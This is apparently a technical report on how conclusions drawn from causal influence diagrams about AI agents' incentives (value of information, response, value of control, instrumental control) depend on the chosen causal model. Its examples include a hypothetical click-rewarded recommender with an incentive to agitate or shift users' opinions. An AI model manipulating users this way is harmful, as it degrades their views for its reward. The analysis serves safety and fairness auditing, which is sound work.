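# Do Incentive Conclusions from Causal Influence Diagrams Depend on the Choice of Causal Model?

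## Causal influence diagrams and the questions asked of them

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decision, the utilities the agent maximises, and other variables that affect the outcome. Its arrows represent causal influence, except that an arrow into the decision shows what the agent observes before deciding. Researchers in AI safety use CIDs to work out what an AI system could gain from learning a fact, reacting to it or changing it, often before anyone has built the system. A standard example is asking whether a recommender that is rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions.

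Plain influence diagrams date from the 1970s, and decision analysts drew them to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used causal influence diagrams (CIDs) to predict what a system will do, assuming that training makes it good at its objective. The method is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs as its formal language, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the analysis as a way to infer an agent's incentives from a given causal graph. But somebody has to supply the graph, and two careful people can draw the same system differently. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents supply it themselves, building a CID of their own task and revising it as they go.

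### Structural causal models

The causal part of a CID comes from Judea Pearl's structural causal model (SCM). In an SCM, all randomness comes from exogenous variables, which represent factors the modeller leaves out. Every other variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own exogenous variable. Everitt and colleagues assume that the exogenous variables are mutually independent. Sampling the exogenous variables and then evaluating the functions in order, parents first, gives every variable a value.

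An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all other functions unchanged. The value Y then takes is written $Y_x$. A soft intervention gives X a new function of the same parents instead of a constant.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the example of a lawn to distinguish three kinds of causal query, or question put to a causal model. A sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 0.9, which answers a query about association. Someone who transplants healthy grass into the lawn should keep that chance at 0.5, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler. This query is about an intervention, and answering it requires knowing the direction of the causal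 arrow. A counterfactual query asks whether this healthy lawn would still have been healthy with the sprinkler off. Answering it also requires knowing the function that determines the grass's health. If the grass follows the sprinkler nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the probability is 0.1. Other functions can fit all the same experiments and give a different answer.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. $Y_{X_d}$ is the value Y would take if X were set to the value it would have had under do(D = d). D itself keeps its actual value, and no other variable is intervened on. One of the incentive definitions below depends on this kind of counterfactual.

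### From a causal model to a decision problem

A CID is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are chance nodes, decision nodes or utility nodes. Utility nodes have no children, and an arrow into a decision is called an information link. The diagram contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds a noise distribution for every node and a function for every node except the decision, whose function is the agent's policy. Given a policy, the SCIM becomes an ordinary SCM, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

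Everitt and colleagues restrict themselves to a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a task with many steps.

In a small example, the recommender chooses posts D, where 0 means neutral and 1 means provocative. The posts affect the user's opinion O (0 for calm, 1 for agitated), which affects clicks U, so the diagram is D → O → U. The simplest SCIM on this diagram sets O = D and U = O. Provocative posts are then optimal, with an expected utility of 1.

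In this model, $U_{O_0}$ is the value of $U$ when the recommender shows provocative posts but the user's opinion is what it would have been after neutral ones. The user is calm, so there is no click and $U_{O_0} = 0$. The version in *Agent Incentives* also has an arrow directly from posts to clicks, since people may click on a provocative post whatever their opinions. There the nested counterfactual separates the part of the effect that runs through opinion from the direct effect.

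### Four incentive concepts

Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy attains in a SCIM M.

**Value of information (VoI).** A variable X has VoI if the agent would do better by observing it before deciding. Formally, $V^*(M_{X \to D}) > V^*(M_{X \not\to D})$, where the two models are the same except that only the first has the information link X → D. X cannot be downstream of D, because the link would then create a cycle. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Guessing blind earns 0.5 on average and looking first earns 1, so observing the coin is worth 0.5.

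**Response incentive (RI).** A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some setting ε of the noise. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in an Alignment Forum essay that the intervention comes after the policy is in place, so the agent cannot plan around it.

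**Value of control (VoC).** X has positive VoC if the agent would do better by choosing the function for X as well as its own policy:

$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} E_\pi[U_{g^X}]$

Here $g^X$ is a soft intervention, so the new function may use only X's existing parents. In the coin game, VoC is again 0.5, since a player who controls the coin can always place it heads up.

**Instrumental control incentive (ICI).** There is an ICI on X, in a situation where the agent has observed $pa_D$, if for every optimal policy π* some alternative decision d gives

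$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$

*Agent Incentives* states this without specifying which d is meant, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) restates it with "some d" made explicit. A good way to picture it, from the Alignment Forum essay, is to give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. X has an ICI if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility.

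The recommender passes this test. Its utility is 1 under its optimal policy and $U_{O_0}$ is 0, so there is an ICI on the user's opinion. But the VoC of that opinion is zero, because the recommender already gets the opinion it needs every time. If the user instead reacts the opposite way one time in ten, the best attainable utility drops to 0.9 and the VoC rises to 0.1. An ICI in a particular SCIM therefore does not guarantee positive VoC in that SCIM, even though people often describe ICI as a refinement of VoC.

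There are four concepts partly for historical reasons. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used only VoI and VoC, which they called "observation incentive" and "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that these include things an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if every altitude sensor were broken beyond repair. RI and ICI restrict the list to what the agent can respond to and what it can influence, respectively.

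*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes ICIs from intentions. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an ICI concerns whether influence over a variable would make a difference under optimal policies. ICIs also exclude side effects. There is no ICI on a variable that has no effect on utility, even if every optimal policy pushes it the same way.

### Reading incentives off the graph

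All these definitions refer to functions and probabilities, but CIDs are attractive because some of the questions can be answered from the graph alone. The clearest example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. The model takes the high school and the student's gender as inputs and outputs a predicted grade. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the prediction and the true grade. By assumption, gender has no effect on the grade or on anything leading to it.

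Finding VoI requires d-separation, a rule for telling whether information can travel along a path between two nodes when certain other nodes are known. On a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless B or something downstream of B is known. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who finds the grass wet and learns that it did not rain suspects the sprinkler. A set of known nodes d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent, given that set, in every model on the graph.

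A diagram admits VoI for X exactly when D and the other observations do not d-separate X from the utilities downstream of D once the link X → D is added. An observation is requisite if it meets this condition and nonrequisite otherwise.

Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first is a chain through the predicted grade, which counts as known because it is the decision itself. The second goes from gender to the predicted grade, then backwards along the arrow from high school. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but the path then passes through high school, an observed fork that blocks it. High school is requisite because no variable between high school and accuracy is observed on the path high school → education → grade → accuracy. Race has no VoI because its only connection to the grade runs through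 high school, which is already observed.

The minimal reduction of a diagram is what remains after deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation. In this example, that removes only the arrow from gender to the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an RI on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, and positive VoC for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. For an ICI on X, the original diagram must have a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, and X may itself be that utility.

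| Variable | VoI | RI | VoC | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Accuracy | not defined | not defined | yes | yes |

For fairness, the relevant row is race. Knowing an applicant's race would not improve the predictions, yet the diagram admits a response incentive (RI) on race through the high school. Everitt and colleagues show that an RI on a sensitive attribute is equivalent to every optimal policy being counterfactually unfair, which means that changing the attribute would change the decision. If the university hides the high school from the model, the directed path from race to the prediction disappears, and so does the RI. But race is now informative about the grade, so it admits VoI. An auditor who checked only one of the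 two concepts would misjudge one of the two designs.

### What it means to admit an incentive

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM with that diagram has it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for causal diagrams in general, that many structural models are compatible with one graph, which represents only what they share.

A "no" in the table is a much stronger verdict than a "yes". "No response incentive on gender" holds for every choice of functions and probabilities on that diagram, so relying on it requires no measurements of schools or grades, provided the arrows are right. "Yes" means only that some choice of functions and probabilities yields the incentive. The proof for ICI uses a very simple choice. It picks a directed path from the decision to a utility, lets each node on the path copy the one before, and sets everything else to zero.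 On D → O → U, this gives exactly the recommender described above. If clicks did not depend on opinion at all, the same diagram would still admit the ICI, but the SCIM would not have it.

Such exceptions need not be rare coincidences, even though Carey cites a result that variables which a graph leaves d-connected are dependent in almost all models with that graph. An incentive requires more than dependence, because the information also has to change what the agent should do. Suppose the grade predictor only predicts pass or fail and earns 1 for being right. Half the applicants come from a school where 90% pass and half from one where 60% pass. High school and grade are dependent, but the best prediction is "pass" for everyone, so the high school has no VoI, and small changes to the percentages don't alter this. If the second school's pass rate were 40% instead, the best policy would predict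 "fail" there, and observing the high school would raise expected accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75.

The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains one click in a million by agitating its users gets the same "yes" as one that gets most of its clicks that way.

### What the modeller chooses

The modeller therefore supplies the functions and probabilities, and if the graph rules out an incentive, changing them cannot create one. The modeller's other choices affect the graph itself.

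A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than a drawn one, because it rules out a direct influence that a drawn arrow only allows. Everitt and colleagues concede that their method requires known causal relationships, but reply that these often follow from how engineers design an agent and its objective. This is a fair reply for what a system observes and what its reward is computed from, but it helps little with how posts affect opinions or how schools affect grades, and the interesting verdicts in both examples depend on those arrows. The Alignment Forum essay argues that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model, so analysts generally cannot avoid the problem by dropping causal assumptions. VoI is an exception among the four, because its criterion does not need the arrows to be causal.

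The modeller also chooses the variables. *Agent Incentives* draws the content recommender with a node for the system's model of the user's opinions, and Carey's thesis draws the same example without it. Neither diagram is wrong, and "opinion" could just as well be split into several nodes.

The analyst must also choose which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. All four concepts refer to a decision and a utility, and the same variable may be a decision in one diagram and a chance node with a fixed rule in another. A related and easily overlooked assumption is that the rules behind the nodes are independent, so that an analyst can change one and hold the others fixed. VoI, for instance, compares the agent's prospects with and without an observation while holding the rest of the world fixed, but an opponent who learns of the new observation may act differently. One way to record such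 links is a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for the rule behind each variable.

Redesigning the system can also change the diagram. For example, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from influenced opinions to reward, and therefore the ICI on those opinions. Dependence on the model is a problem only when the diagram changes while the system stays the same.

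Even then, "model-dependence" runs together two situations that call for different treatment. In one, the models conflict. Suppose one analyst's model says that gender makes no difference to the education a student gets at a given school, and another's says that girls there are taught better. On the second model's diagram, the path gender → education → grade → accuracy is open, gender becomes requisite, and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. The analysts disagree about the cohort, at least one of their models is false, and evidence about teaching could show which. (The evidence can be hard to get. Some conflicting models predict the same behaviour under every policy.)

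In the other situation, both models are accurate and differ only in detail. For example, provocative posts might agitate a user about both politics and football, and the user clicks when agitated about either. A coarse model has one variable O for whether the user is agitated at all, with O = D and U = O, and as before there is an ICI on O. A finer model has a variable for each topic. Provocative posts are still optimal. If the politics variable alone took the value that neutral posts would have given it, the user would be calm about politics but still agitated about football, and would still click. Expected utility would be unchanged, so there is no ICI on the political opinion, and by the same reasoning none on the football opinion.

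An analyst with the coarse model and an analyst with the fine one would agree on the facts about the user, and no experiment would favour either model. But if asked whether the recommender has an incentive to change the user's opinions, the first would answer "yes" and the second would answer "no" for each topic. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy. An engineer who took the two negative answers to mean that the recommender was safe would ship one that agitates its users every time.

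## Models that predict the same behaviour but imply different incentives

Two models can assume different causal relationships and still predict exactly the same behaviour from an agent. No amount of data on the agent's behaviour can then favour one model over the other, even though the two may imply different incentives. How serious this is depends on which of the four incentive concepts the analyst is asking about, because some require much more causal information than others.

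Causal models can agree to three degrees. Policy-equivalent models give the same joint distribution of their variables under every policy of the agent. Interventionally equivalent models also agree on the result of every intervention on every variable. Counterfactually equivalent models agree, in addition, on what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention. These degrees are close to seeing, doing and imagining, the three layers that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Policy equivalence requires slightly more than agreement about seeing, because changing the policy is an intervention on the decision.

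| Query | What two models must share to be certain of agreeing |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies, attainable utility | Policy equivalence |
| VoI of X | Policy equivalence, if the decision does not affect X in either model |
| VoC of X | Interventional equivalence, and the same parents for X |
| ICI on X | Counterfactual equivalence, though interventional equivalence is enough on some diagrams |
| RI on X | Counterfactual equivalence |

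### Two recommenders with the same logs

Take two invented models of the recommender. In both, opinion follows the posts exactly (O = D), as before. The models differ only in why the user clicks:

- In model A, agitation causes clicks. The user clicks with probability 0.5 + 0.3·O.
- In model B, the posts themselves attract clicks, and agitation is a by-product. The user clicks with probability 0.5 + 0.3·D.

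Both models predict a click rate of 0.5 after neutral posts and 0.8 after provocative ones, so D = 1 is the optimal policy in both. A company could not tell the models apart even by trying every possible policy on its users.

Suppose the recommender shows provocative posts, but the user's opinion is what it would have been after neutral ones. The click rate falls to 0.5 in model A but stays at 0.8 in model B. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion only in model A.

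An experiment that manipulated users' opinions directly would distinguish the models. Experimenters would have to keep users calm while showing them provocative posts and measure how often they clicked, which may not be feasible or ethical. The models fit the logs equally well only because the posts completely determine users' opinions. If one user in ten reacted the opposite way, some users would stay calm after seeing provocative posts, and the company could check whether they click at a rate of 0.5 or 0.8.

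As in the earlier recommender, opinion has no VoC in either model, but a small change can make the models disagree. Suppose provocative posts also put some readers off, so the click rate is 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D in model A and 0.5 + 0.2·D in model B. Both models now predict a click rate of 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.7 for provocative ones. In model A, a recommender that could set opinions directly would agitate its users while showing them neutral posts, raising the click rate to 0.8. Opinion therefore has a VoC of 0.1 in model A and still has none in model B.

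Everitt and colleagues make the same point in an appendix with two pairs of diagrams. In one pair, as with A and B, only one diagram has an arrow from X to the utility. Both diagrams have the same distributions under every policy, but X has an ICI and positive VoC only in the diagram with the arrow.

The two models in the other pair differ in the direction of the arrow between two variables, X and Y. For example, suppose Y is whether a user follows football and X is whether the user's profile lists it, with X = Y and half the users being fans. The recommender sees the profile. It earns 2 for showing a football post to someone whose profile lists football, 1 for showing another post to anyone else, and nothing for a mismatch. If being a fan determines the profile, then turning someone into a fan changes the profile and therefore the posts, so there is a response incentive on Y. Y also has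 a VoC of 0.5, because a recommender that could turn everyone into a fan would earn 2 per user instead of 1.5. If the profile determines who becomes a fan (perhaps people take up whatever the site lists for them), changing Y affects neither the posts nor the utility, so there is no response incentive on Y and its VoC is 0.

These two models are harder to tell apart than A and B. Any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order, so no one could infer the direction of the arrow from the recommender's logs, even if profiles were often wrong.

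### An older definition of "causal"

All four appendix diagrams count as causal under the definition in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994). A variable is in the *fixed set* if it would take the same value whatever the decision-maker chose. It is in the *conditional fixed set* given other variables C if its value can't change with the decision as long as the values of C stay the same. Under this definition, an influence diagram is causal if every node is in the conditional fixed set given its parents.

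Model B passes this test even if model A is the true model. The only parent of clicks in model B is the decision, so once the decision is held constant, it can no longer change the clicks. The football diagrams also pass, because the posts affect neither the profile nor the user's interest in football. Both variables are therefore in the fixed set, and the definition does not constrain the arrow between them.

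Heckerman and Shachter deliberately defined causes relative to a set of available decisions. They wanted an account of causes for people who have to act, and argued that recognising a cause is of no benefit to someone who cannot intervene. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they suggest that someone could reasonably believe that gender is a cause of breast cancer relative to a decision about altering chromosomes at conception, but not relative to a decision about a sex-change operation at birth. They also prove that if the available decisions include one for setting each variable, and the causes form an acyclic graph, the result is a structural causal model like Pearl's.

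So if the only decision is which posts to show, model B contains everything the recommender needs. Everitt and colleagues conclude that VoC, ICI and RI require the stronger notion of causality, and the older definition helps explain why. These concepts depend on what would happen if a user's opinion were set directly or a user's interests were changed, and the agent has neither option. An analyst who considers these interventions in effect adds a decision that the agent does not have.

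One could object that a difference in incentives that never shows up in behaviour is an idle difference. It stops being idle as soon as someone plans to change the system. Suppose the company adds a feature that calms users down after each session of provocative posts, before they decide whether to click. Model A predicts that clicks will fall and model B predicts that they won't. (An agent that had to keep performing well after such a change would need to know which model was right.)

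### What behaviour does settle

A policy's expected utility depends only on the joint distribution under that policy. Policy-equivalent models therefore give the same ranking of policies, the same optimal policies and the same maximum expected utility.

Value of information takes one more step, because a policy that observes X is not among the policies of the original model. Suppose that the decision does not affect X. If the agent could observe X as well as its usual observations $pa_D$, the best it could do is

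$\sum_{x,\,pa_D} P(x, pa_D)\, \max_d E[U \mid x, pa_D, d]$

Data from an agent that tries all its decisions at random, regardless of what it observes, would supply every term in the formula. Because the choice is random, any difference in utility between decisions in a given situation must be due to the decisions. The formula does not depend on the direction of the arrows among the other variables or on the effect of intervening on X. Policy-equivalent models therefore give X the same VoI, which is why the graphical criterion for VoI did not need causal arrows.

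The condition that the decision does not affect X is a real restriction. In one casino game, a player bets on heads or tails and wins 1 if the bet matches the coin. In an honest casino, the croupier tosses a fair coin under a cup before the player bets. In a different casino, the croupier waits for the bet, draws a ticket marked "win" or "lose" with equal probability, and then places the coin to match the bet if the ticket is marked "win" and to differ from it otherwise. Bets, coins and winnings have the same joint distribution in both casinos under every betting policy. In the honest casino, seeing the coin before betting is worth 0.5. In the other, the VoI of the coin is undefined because the croupier doesn't place the coin until the player has bet.

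Heckerman and Shachter illustrate a related warning with a bet on a fair coin. The bettor has the same chance of winning with heads or tails, so a diagram of probabilities that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. But whether the bettor wins a particular toss depends on the bet. One variable can therefore influence another in every single case while being statistically independent of it, which makes response incentives so hard to test.

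### When experiments are not enough

Suppose that a city assigns students to two high schools, numbered 0 and 1, by lottery. Each student's group X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so is each student's ticket. In the *plain* lottery, the ticket determines the school Z. In the *crossed* lottery, the ticket works as usual for group 0 but has the opposite meaning for group 1. In symbols, Z = X xor ticket, where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Later a university's model sees each applicant's school, and it earns 1 if its prediction D equals Z. (Perhaps only students from school 1 go on to pass.)

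No experiment on the group, the school, the prediction or the payoff can distinguish these lotteries. In both, half of each group goes to each school. Changing a student's group leaves the probability of attending each school at one half, and moving a student to a different school doesn't affect the student's group. The two models are interventionally equivalent, and D = Z is the only optimal policy in both.

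Yet only the crossed lottery produces a response incentive on the group, because if the student had been in the other group, the same ticket would have sent them to the other school and changed the prediction. In the plain lottery, changing the student's group would not have affected the prediction.

The same problem affects counterfactual fairness, which requires that, for applicants with given observations and a given group, each decision is as probable as it would have been had their group been different. Take an applicant from group 0 at school 1 who is predicted to pass. Had this applicant been in group 1, the probability of the same prediction would be 1 under the plain lottery and 0 under the crossed one. Every optimal predictor is therefore unfair in the crossed city, while the same predictor is fair in the plain one, and no experiments on these four variables could show a regulator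 which city is the real one.

Everitt and colleagues' proof that response incentives and unfairness are equivalent has to account for policies that randomise. Fairness compares probabilities, while a response incentive concerns individual cases, so a randomising policy could keep its probabilities constant while its decision changes in particular cases. The proof replaces such a policy with one that always picks the lowest-ranked of the decisions the original might have taken. Those decisions were all equally good, so the new policy is still optimal, and it no longer responds to the attribute.

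Some readers will take the example as an argument against counterfactual fairness, because nobody's prospects in the crossed city depend on their group, and as many students would have done better in the other group as would have done worse. The opposite reaction is also reasonable, because a rejected applicant there could truthfully complain that the same ticket would have got them in if they had been in the other group.

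### How much experiments leave open

The lottery example depends on students having exactly the same odds of attending school 1 whatever their group. If experiments showed that changing students' group changed those odds, some students would have to be switching schools, and the predictor would have to be responding to that. Experiments can therefore establish a response incentive, but finding equal odds can't rule one out, and equal odds are what the designer of a fair lottery aims for.

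Even when the probability of an effect differs with and without its cause, those probabilities don't determine *how many* people the cause affects. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) construct two models of a binary cause and a binary effect. In both models, the effect has probability 2/3 without the cause and 1/3 with it, but the cause makes a difference to every individual in one model and to only a third of them in the other.

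This freedom arises because there are more unknowns than a trial can measure. Heckerman and Shachter consider a doctor who advises patients for or against a treatment. Compliers follow the advice and defiers do the opposite, while always-takers take the treatment and never-takers refuse it whatever the doctor says. Describing the proportions of these four kinds of patients takes three independent numbers, but a trial that randomises the recommendation yields only two, the share of patients who take the treatment in each arm. The plain lottery corresponds to a population split equally between always-takers and never-takers, and the crossed lottery to one split equally between compliers and defiers.

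Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, characterise exactly which counterfactuals an analyst can infer from experiments. A standard example that requires further assumptions is the joint distribution of one variable's values under two different interventions. A common assumption is monotonicity, which rules out change in one direction. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of physical activity and diabetes. No trial can measure the probability that activity causes diabetes in people who would otherwise have avoided it, but an analyst may set that probability to zero on the grounds that exercise does not cause diabetes. In the lottery, the corresponding assumption is that moving from group 0 to group 1 never takes a student out of school 1. Together with equal odds, this implies that no student switches, which leaves only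 the plain lottery. But an analyst who was unsure about the lottery had no independent reason to believe the assumption.

Cleverer experiments can test some counterfactuals directly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomisation, in which the experimenter gives some of a variable's children a new value while the others receive the original. For example, when an experimenter swaps the name on a job application, the employer reacts to the new name, but the applicant's education still reflects the old one. This method doesn't help with the lottery, because we would need to know which schools the same student would attend as a member of each group, and the lottery assigns each student only once.

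*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) concludes that judgements about counterfactuals that no experiment can test rest on conviction and choice. For example, if a patient, Alice, received a treatment in a trial and recovered, no experiment can show whether she would have recovered without it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) goes further and calls the choice of counterfactual assumptions arbitrary. It shows how to separate this choice from the testable part of a model, so that an analyst can try different assumptions without changing anything that experiments have established.

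The word "arbitrary" describes Alice's case better than the lottery. The city has a rule for reading tickets, and anyone who looked it up, or compared a few tickets with the schools they led to, would know which lottery it was. The counterfactual is untestable because the ticket is not among the measured variables. Similarly, Heckerman and Shachter note that the mechanism linking smoking to cancer in a particular person is not directly observable, but that testing how susceptible the person's lung tissue is could still reveal something about it. Software is often closer to the lottery, since engineers can read the code that maps an attribute and a random seed to an outcome, but there is no such code for a student's upbringing or a user's change of opinion.

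The lottery also shows that interventional equivalence is not enough to determine VoC. If the agent instead earns 1 whenever the school number equals the group number, whatever it predicts, expected utility is 0.5 under both lotteries. An agent that controls Z can choose a new function for it, but only a function of Z's existing parents. In the crossed lottery X is one of them, so the agent can set Z = X and earn 1, while in the plain lottery Z has no parents and utility stays at 0.5. The VoC of the school is therefore 0.5 in one model and zero in the other, although both models predict the same result for every experiment. Adding an arrow from X to Z in the plain lottery would raise its VoC to 0.5 as well, even if Z's function ignored X. Interventionally equivalent models that give Z the same parents agree on its VoC, because experiments determine what any new function of those parents would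 achieve.

### Effects along some paths only

Instrumental control incentives are sometimes testable. Carey and colleagues observed in a footnote that an ICI amounts to a nonzero natural indirect effect, a quantity that statisticians use to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For models A and B, with d* as the optimal decision and d as the alternative,

$E[U_{O_d}] = \sum_o P(O = o \mid do(D = d))\; E[U \mid do(D = d^*, O = o)]$

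Each factor on the right could be measured in an experiment. Users are certain to be calm after neutral posts, and the click rate of calm users who see provocative posts is 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the model.

The formula fails when the decision affects some variable W that influences utility both through X and in another way. In an invented example, the noise N is a fair coin. The *independent* model has W = N, and the *linked* model has W = D xor N. In both models, X is a copy of W and utility is D + (X xor W), so the agent gets 1 for choosing D = 1 and another 1 if X and W differ. Since X normally copies W, they never differ, and the optimal decision is D = 1 with a utility of 1.

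Suppose X takes the value it would have had under D = 0, while everything else stays as it is under D = 1. In the independent model, W does not depend on the decision, so X does not change and utility is still 1. In the linked model, W would have had the opposite value under D = 0, so X takes that opposite value while W keeps its actual one. The two then differ, and utility is 2. Only the linked model has an ICI on X.

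Experiments can't distinguish these models either. W is a fair coin whichever decision the agent takes, and X copies W. An experimenter who fixes X at 0 or 1 makes X differ from W half the time, which gives an expected utility of 1.5 under D = 1 in both models.

The ICI in the linked model is also odd, because the agent would get more utility if the effect of its decision on W had not reached X. The definition requires only that utility would be different without this influence, so it counts influence that lowers utility as well as influence that raises it.

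Avin and colleagues proved a general result about path-specific effects that covers this case. In a path-specific effect, a change in a cause travels along some paths of a graph while the other paths carry the cause's original value. In their terms, W is a *recanting witness* because it has to pass on the effect of D = 0 along the path to X and the effect of D = 1 along its own path to utility. If the noise variables are independent, as they are in a SCIM, the complete set of experiments determines a path-specific effect exactly when the graph has no recanting witness.

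In their main example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same painkillers they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can answer this, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness.

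Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid for AI systems that act over many steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide an environment into a "delicate" part, such as users' political views, which the agent should not use as a means to its ends, and an ordinary part. They want to reward the agent only for effects that bypass the delicate part. The ordinary state is a recanting witness because an action changes it at the next step, and it then affects both later rewards and the later delicate state. They conclude that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. (Their statement of the criterion has a stray negation, but they apply it correctly.) Further assumptions about how counterfactuals are related can make the effects identifiable, and Farquhar et al. suggest that such assumptions are acceptable in simulated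 environments.

Their practical solution does not require knowing the true counterfactual. The designers choose how the delicate state would evolve, for instance by holding it at its initial value, and train the agent as if their choice were correct. In one example, an agent is fetching ice cream and a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10, or go the long way for a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but if the training objective treats the person as still standing on the path, pushing brings no gain and the agent takes the long way.

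Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated content recommender, where it slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The real environment still has a path from posts through preferences to clicks, but the model that the agent trains on does not. The statement that the agent has no ICI on preferences is therefore true only of that model.

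## Leaving out, adding and merging variables

No causal model includes every variable. Accurate diagrams of the same recommender might have one node for the user's opinion, one for their opinion on each topic, or no opinion node. If a modeller removes a variable correctly, value of information (VoI), response incentives (RI) and instrumental control incentives (ICI) on the remaining variables stay the same, and only value of control (VoC) can change. But simply erasing a variable can produce a diagram that wrongly rules out an incentive, and merging several variables into one can create or destroy an ICI.

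### Removing a variable by substitution

Marginalising a variable means removing it from a model while keeping every relation among the remaining variables. In *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) do this by substituting the variable's own function wherever the variable appears in a child's function. The removed variable's noise then becomes an input to the child.

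For the recommender whose users react the opposite way one time in ten, let N be 1 on those occasions and 0 otherwise, so that O = D xor N and U = O. Substituting for O gives U = D xor N. The diagram shrinks from D → O → U to D → U, and N becomes part of the noise in clicks.

After a variable is removed, the remaining variables take the same values as before, for every setting of the noise and every intervention on them. Counterfactuals, including nested ones, are built from these values, so they also stay the same. Bongers and colleagues prove this with a "twin" model, which has two copies of every variable and one shared set of noise. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened, and the modeller removes the variable from both. Their result also covers models with cycles, if the equations for the removed variables have exactly one solution. Acyclic models always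 meet this condition.

Suppose the modeller removes a variable other than X, the decision, its observations and the utilities. The agent's available policies and their expected utilities stay the same, so the same policies are optimal. VoI, RI and ICI on X don't change either, because they compare expected utilities or counterfactual values of variables that are still in the model. In the university example, a modeller could remove education and draw an arrow directly from high school to grade. Race would still have no VoI, and the diagram would still admit an RI on it.

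The modeller has to keep the observations because the agent's policy is a function of them. Removing the high school in the same way would add an arrow from race to the prediction, so the diagram would show a predictor that sees each applicant's race. That predictor has different policies to choose from than one that sees only the school.

Removing a variable also removes every question about it. In the earlier pair of recommenders, agitation caused the clicks in model A and was a by-product in model B. Without the opinion node, users click with probability 0.5 + 0.3·D in both models, so the two are identical. An engineer who has only this coarser model can't conclude that the recommender has no incentive to agitate users, because the model has no opinion node. Adding a variable doesn't change the answers to the old questions, except possibly for VoC, but the modeller has to decide whether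 the finer model should look like A or like B, and can't work that out from the coarse model.

*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) gives a matching procedure for graphs. To remove a variable, the procedure first draws an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children, and then deletes the arrows into the variable. If the variable has at most one child, it can now be dropped, because the child's noise can absorb it. If it has several, they share a source of noise, and Evans records this with a special edge that joins all of them, because edges that join only two variables at a time can't represent every case in which three or more share a hidden cause. Removing variables in a different order gives the same final graph.

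This procedure sometimes draws an arrow that doesn't match any dependence in the functions. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, X3 = X1 and X2 = X1 − X3. Substituting for X3 gives X2 = 0, which doesn't depend on X1, but the graph still has an arrow from X1 to X2. An extra arrow like this can make a diagram admit an incentive that the model doesn't have, but it can't make the diagram rule out an incentive that the model does have.

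### Value of control depends on the drawn parents

VoC is the exception because Everitt and colleagues let an agent that controls X use only X's noise and X's parents in the diagram, and removing a variable can change which variables are its parents.

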